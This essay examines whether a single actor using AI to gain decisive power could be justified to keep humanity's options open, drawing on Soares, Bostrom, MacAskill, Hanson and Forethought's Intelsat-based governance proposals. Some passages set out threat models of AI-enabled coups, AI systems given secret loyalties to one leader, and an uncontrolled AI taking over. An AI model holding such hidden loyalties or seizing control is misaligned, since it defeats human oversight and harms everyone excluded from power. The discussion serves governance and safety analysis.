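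The example of the savers and spenders shows how such conditions could work. Suppose each group securely owns its own land, each group's land can support at most ten times its starting wealth, and there is no other land to claim. The savers reach the limit after 78 years, when they hold 82% of the total. The spenders reach it after about 231 years, and the shares return to 50% each. In this case, a longer wait would undo the savers' advantage. But if the savers can buy unclaimed land next door in the meantime, the limit no longer protects the spenders' share.

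Selection is also weaker when children don't inherit their parents' values. The savers' grandchildren might become spenders, or give the money away. AI systems could prevent such changes by keeping each group's values fixed, as in Forethought's lock-in scenario. The groups that grow faster would then keep increasing their share of resources.

The two groups could instead agree at the start that each will have half the votes on the final decision, however rich either becomes. The savers could then keep saving without gaining a greater say. Neither group would give up anything by agreeing in the first year, when they are equally wealthy, but if they waited a century, the savers would have to give up most of their advantage. The agreement is therefore easiest to make before anyone knows who will gain from waiting. It would leave open what humanity does with the mountain or the galaxies, but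 it would settle who decides, and people might later want to revise that choice.

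## Can protecting humanity's options justify one actor gaining decisive power?

An agreement to split votes equally between the savers and the spenders does little unless somebody can stop the richer group from ignoring it. Bans on claiming asteroids or building dangerous AI need enforcers too. One response is that a well-meaning actor should become strong enough to protect everyone's choices, then give up that power once the danger has passed.

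The family with the inherited house could face a similar proposal. There seems to be a fire, the relatives argue about what to do, and the eldest sister takes all the keys and orders everyone out. She promises to return the keys when the fire is out. To judge her plan, the others need to know whether there really is a fire, whether they could put it out together, whether she will keep her promise, and who could make her keep it.

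In the AI version of the argument, a hostile government might use AI to make its rule permanent, or an AI that nobody controls might take over or kill everyone. Either would destroy most of humanity's options. The argument is that only an actor with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, could reliably prevent these outcomes.

### Who makes the argument?

Few people defend every step, but the AI researcher Nate Soares comes close in *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but doesn't expect one, so he thinks a small group will probably have to carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic intervention that ends the immediate danger of somebody destroying the world with AI. He also considers it "morally imperative" that this group doesn't directly decide how the future goes. He thinks it should stabilise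 the world and then pass the larger choice back to "some healthy process" that allows for moral growth.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis supports only part of this argument. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen 2023) quotes it as the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Leaving it would take much stronger policing or global governance, but the resulting order needn't be one country's empire. A democratic world government would count as what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a world with a single decision-making authority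 at the top.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) defends a lead in AI for the United States and its allies, but not dominance by one actor. It argues that they could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, partly by tightening export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic expects such a lead to let democracies shape the rules for AI, reduce the pressure to skip safety measures, and improve the prospects for safety talks with China. The paper describes a contest with no finish line, and doesn't propose that anybody take control and hand it back later.

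MacAskill comes closer to the argument in his August 2025 essay for Forethought. He writes that a country or coalition that is well ahead could slow AI development at the crucial time, or stop and restart it, without losing its lead. For instance, it could decline to pool different companies' computers, even though pooling them would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. But he sees a strong risk that such plans end with "a single extremely powerful entity", which would make autocracy more likely. He therefore favours versions that divide power within the leading country, balance it among several democracies, or give the task to a fully global project.

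### The lock-in paradox

Someone who wants to keep the future open may have to close some options permanently. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox" (quoted in Hanson 2022, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). He argues that if nobody restrains competition, the ideologies that produce the greatest military power and try to eliminate their competitors will suppress all the others. He concludes that society has to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

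A constitution that limits presidents to two terms takes away the voters' option of a third term to protect their option of choosing somebody else later. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) similarly suggests that an institution could resist every change except those from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It adds that building such an institution might require some of the same procedures as locking in particular values.

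The paradox is a good reply to anyone who objects to all permanent rules, but it does little to justify letting one actor write and enforce the rules alone. For example, a term limit protects elections only if someone other than the president can enforce it.

### How bad would the alternative have to be?

Suppose the future has an 80% chance of staying open if nobody dominates the world. Suppose also that an actor who gains dominance removes every outside threat, so the future stays open if and only if the actor later gives up its power. If a failed attempt to gain dominance would change nothing, the attempt is worthwhile only if the actor, having succeeded, would have more than an 80% chance of giving up its power. This threshold is the same however likely the attempt is to succeed.

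Someone who thinks the future has only a 5% chance of going well if no actor gains decisive power can accept a much less trustworthy actor than someone more optimistic can. These different expectations explain much of the disagreement. Soares, for example, expects that if nobody acts, "the world ends ignominiously".

In practice, a failed attempt could start a race. If the attempt has a 50% chance of success, and failure would reduce the original 80% to 60%, even an actor certain to hand over its power would not improve the odds. Other solutions also raise the standard an actor must meet. If a treaty could increase the chance from 80% to 90%, the actor would need to be more than 90% likely to give up power.

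We don't know how likely humanity's options are to stay open without one actor powerful enough to protect them. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which civilisation is extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes its own end nearly inevitable, even with today's weak controls. He places the two on a continuum and thinks the evidence doesn't justify confidence that the world isn't vulnerable.

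To show how a civilisation could overlook such a danger, he imagines a planet covered in magnesium sand, with a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But a chemist who produced a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand. The burning magnesium would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire could spread across the planet. Until the inhabitants understood the chemistry, warnings about such a fire would sound absurd.

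This is a reason to take unknown dangers seriously, but it doesn't determine how much power anyone should seize. Nielsen also observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several "very power-oriented people" to found what became the leading AI companies. If several actors each believe that only they can be trusted with a decisive lead, their belief in the threat may bring it closer.

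### Is dominance necessary?

A commenter on Soares's essay instead proposed an agreement between the major powers, followed by treaties against proliferation and rules for companies and individuals. The commenter reasoned that new technologies usually reach the richest states first, then smaller states and large companies, and only later individuals.

Rob Bensinger, who helped to edit the essay, replied that there might be too little time. In Go, the best AI went from being unable to beat any professional to being unbeatable by professionals in less than a year. Bensinger expected a similarly short transition in science, perhaps one year and at most about five. The commenter answered that states can move faster than people assume. The United Kingdom proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, while the New START treaty on nuclear arms took about two years.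 On these figures, diplomacy could work if the transition takes five years but probably not if it takes one, unless governments start well before it begins.

A leading country may also need much less than dominance to gain more time. MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that the leading country could pause the most advanced AI development for a month and then decide whether to extend the pause. A lead of several months would be enough for that. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the American lead over China was "at least several months", though with considerable uncertainty.

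A small lead could very quickly become decisive. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) describe how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a world government without anybody planning it. They define AGI as AI that matches human experts at nearly all economically relevant thinking. If the project's AI rapidly improved itself, the project might automate 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing a rival system. They call this speculative. How far the project got would depend on how fast and for how long AI improved, and how much of that improvement happened inside one project.

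An agreement might give the leader the same breathing space without this danger. MacAskill proposes that the United States could credibly promise China a share of the benefits and respect for its sovereignty in return for being allowed to go first. He argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. That is true for people whose values can be satisfied with limited resources, but anyone who values resources in proportion to their quantity would be indifferent. The offer therefore also depends on fear of war or of losing control of AI, either of which would shrink the pie for everyone.

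### Would the guardian give power back?

Soares offers several reasons for optimism. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, people will have time to find a good process. Most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals. He thinks a group competent enough to make AI safe is more likely than most to see this. He even guesses that an AI acting on what he personally would want after thinking it through would choose much the same future as one acting for all humanity.

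These reasons concern the people who solve the technical problem, but somebody else could end up in charge. A government might take over the company, or a new director might replace the old one. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the project itself would choose whether to return power.

Good intentions could count against giving one actor decisive power. One commenter on Soares's essay finds it hard to choose between protecting the future's freedom and abolishing suffering, and would most dread being offered a button that ended all suffering but locked in the commenter's own opinions about what makes life good. A guardian with decisive power would have such a button, and one who cared deeply about suffering might feel obliged to press it.

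In the past, rulers who refused to leave needed the support of soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, analyse how AI could remove that check. Someone could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, or give them secret loyalties that nobody can detect. A small group could also keep the best AI for military strategy, hacking or weapons design to itself. If the guardian's army and civil service consist of loyal AI systems, there are no soldiers or officials who can refuse to help the guardian stay past the handover date.

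A reader commenting on this work adds that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI to do it, and can't easily have people monitor it. A plan to protect the world from unsafe AI could therefore give unsafe AI its best opportunity.

### How temporary control becomes permanent

The guardian might never openly break its promise, because it could keep saying that the danger hadn't quite passed. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government very likely to stay in power for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40. If the periods keep doubling and the government has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has about a 60% chance of lasting through ten periods, or 10,230 years.

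Finnveden and colleagues explain why such a government might last much longer than past ones. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems, unlike human dictators, need not die. New technologies have often favoured new values, but this would stop once a society had invented everything important. Each of these changes might make little difference alone. For example, Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

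To stop its AI systems' goals from drifting, the institution could have many of the systems, with slightly different experiences, judge each hard question and then follow the majority. It could even forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would halt progress in philosophy. With uncontested economic and military dominance, it could also watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution backed by most of the world's powers could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. They are more confident that it could preserve information than that it could keep AI goals stable, and they argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it.

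Hanson doubts that immortality brings stability. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change, and software can be copied forever but still decays. These examples are a good reason to question predictions of stability over millions of years, but they are less reassuring about the first few centuries, which would be long enough to settle who owns the galaxies.

### Who could stop the guardian?

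Some proposals build checks into the dominant project itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised auditors, a team that estimates catastrophic risk independently of the people managing that risk, and plans for responding to an internal power grab. Drawing on work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, MacAskill suggests that AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with coups, that even senior executives should have limited access, and that the armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers.

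Leaders can also promise restraint. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* describes an essay by Dario Amodei, who says democracies should use AI for defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". His concerns include mass surveillance and swarms of fully autonomous weapons. Such limits work while courts, voters or rival companies can punish a leader who ignores them.

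These outside checks may be too slow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagines the last century's technological progress happening in ten years while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then last little more than a day. A court case that takes a year would end after a decade's worth of progress.

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a check by several governments. In their simplified model, any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders would all have to cooperate, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But this assumes the leaders' ambitions are unrelated. If there were a 5% chance of a crisis that turned all four countries authoritarian together, the risk would be at least 5%, about thirty times higher. A commenter on their note similarly worries that citizens of different democracies might form rival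 worldwide factions, leaving a single political system that can fail all at once.

### Hanson's objection to the long reflection

Even a trustworthy guardian would need a great deal of power to keep options open for centuries. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that this counts against the long reflection itself, the proposed period of deciding what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Many small choices by different people push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thinks that coordination would deserve to be called "world government".

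He also fears that the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it with a veto.

Ord had already tried to avoid this. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Ord favours "the bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" that would stop one or two countries from endangering humanity's future. On this view, the rules of a reflection could forbid launching starships or giving an AI permanent authority, while leaving cities, religions and family life free to change. But competition could still reshape the values of the people who finally choose, and preventing that would again require the world government Hanson describes.

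Another reply is MacAskill's one-month pause, in which the leading country would invite every other country to spend the month writing a constitution for a world with AGI. The delegates could adopt a temporary one-year version and then meet again. Nobody would have to commit to centuries of waiting, and people could decide on each extension with newer evidence and better advice.

Under a rule of this kind, the pause ends unless people renew it, so a small group can't prolong it by vetoing its end. But the pause could end too soon. For a pause renewed monthly to have an even chance of lasting ten years, each renewal would need about a 99.4% chance of passing. One commenter points out that constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer, could themselves amount to gradual lock-in. Expiry dates help only if the people who benefit from the arrangement can't decide the renewal alone.

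Hanson guesses that central bodies with the power to limit competition would make values converge much faster than competition itself. *On What We Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a critical discussion of MacAskill's book, recommends studying institutions that prevent empires and sustain cultural diversity. However, *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that, according to several prominent theories of international relations, humanity will probably come under a world system of governance if it doesn't go extinct. If so, the long reflection wouldn't be the only path that needs world governance, and Hanson's concern about who controls it would apply to the other paths too.

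### Intelsat and expiring mandates

Intelsat is a precedent for a dominant country accepting a temporary arrangement and later losing its majority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts the history of this organisation, which built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1964 the United States was far ahead in this technology and could have built a system alone, but it instead signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

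The agreements gave countries votes according to their expected use of the network. The United States began with 60.1%, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members holding 12.5% of all votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members couldn't agree within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for certain matters, including budgets and launches, so the Europeans couldn't block these indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

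Other countries accepted American control partly because the interim agreements required new negotiations, which began in 1969. The definitive agreements took effect in 1973, after an interim period of about nine years. They capped the American share of votes at 40%, took management away from the American company that had run the network, and created a procedure for setting up separate systems. The United States gave up its majority, as it had expected to.

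The United States still needed its partners throughout those years. Other countries had to build ground stations or allow Americans to build them, and the United States wanted their goodwill in the Cold War. Its majority on a satellite committee also gave it no way to disarm them. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage would not need anyone's cooperation, so Intelsat is better evidence for sharing power early than for trusting a dominant actor to return it.

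Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to AI. MacAskill proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI or when to deploy it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders.

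The plan also includes physical checks. The members would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained AI, and each founder would hold a part. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. These checks would make a promise to share power easier to enforce, but MacAskill doesn't know whether the encryption is technically feasible, and one unencrypted copy could be enough to defeat it.

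The mandate would last until five years after the development of AGI, or until 2045 if that came sooner. Five years could be too long if the project became a world government within the first year. An earlier date, or one tied to the AI's measured abilities, would leave the partners with more bargaining power. The treaty would also have to specify what happens if they can't agree on a successor. The United States could gain by delaying if the old rules continued, but a country outside the project might catch up if the project had to stop.

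### Which options does each arrangement close?

All these arrangements take options away from somebody, even if they protect humanity's options as a whole.

| Arrangement | Who could still refuse | Options it closes |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant actor that promises to step back | Nobody, once it is dominant | Everyone else's ability to reject its terms |
| Several companies in one leading country | Rival companies, courts and voters | Most foreigners' chance to share in the decisions |
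| A coalition of democracies | The member governments | Members' freedom to train the most advanced AI outside the project |
| A project led by the United Nations | Many governments, including autocracies | Quick action when governments disagree |
| Rival states with no agreement | The rivals | A long pause by any one of them without losing ground |

MacAskill tentatively prefers the coalition, but concedes that his group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. He and Hadshar argue that the coalition would still capture most of the benefit, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. This argument treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable. Someone in an excluded country could reply that having no vote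 is just as bad for each of the billions left out, and may resist the project for that reason.

MacAskill and Hadshar would also fix each country's share of the votes so that no country could gain control by creating vast numbers of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair as real populations changed, and the countries that benefited might refuse to revise them. This is another reason MacAskill and Hadshar want the first arrangement to expire.
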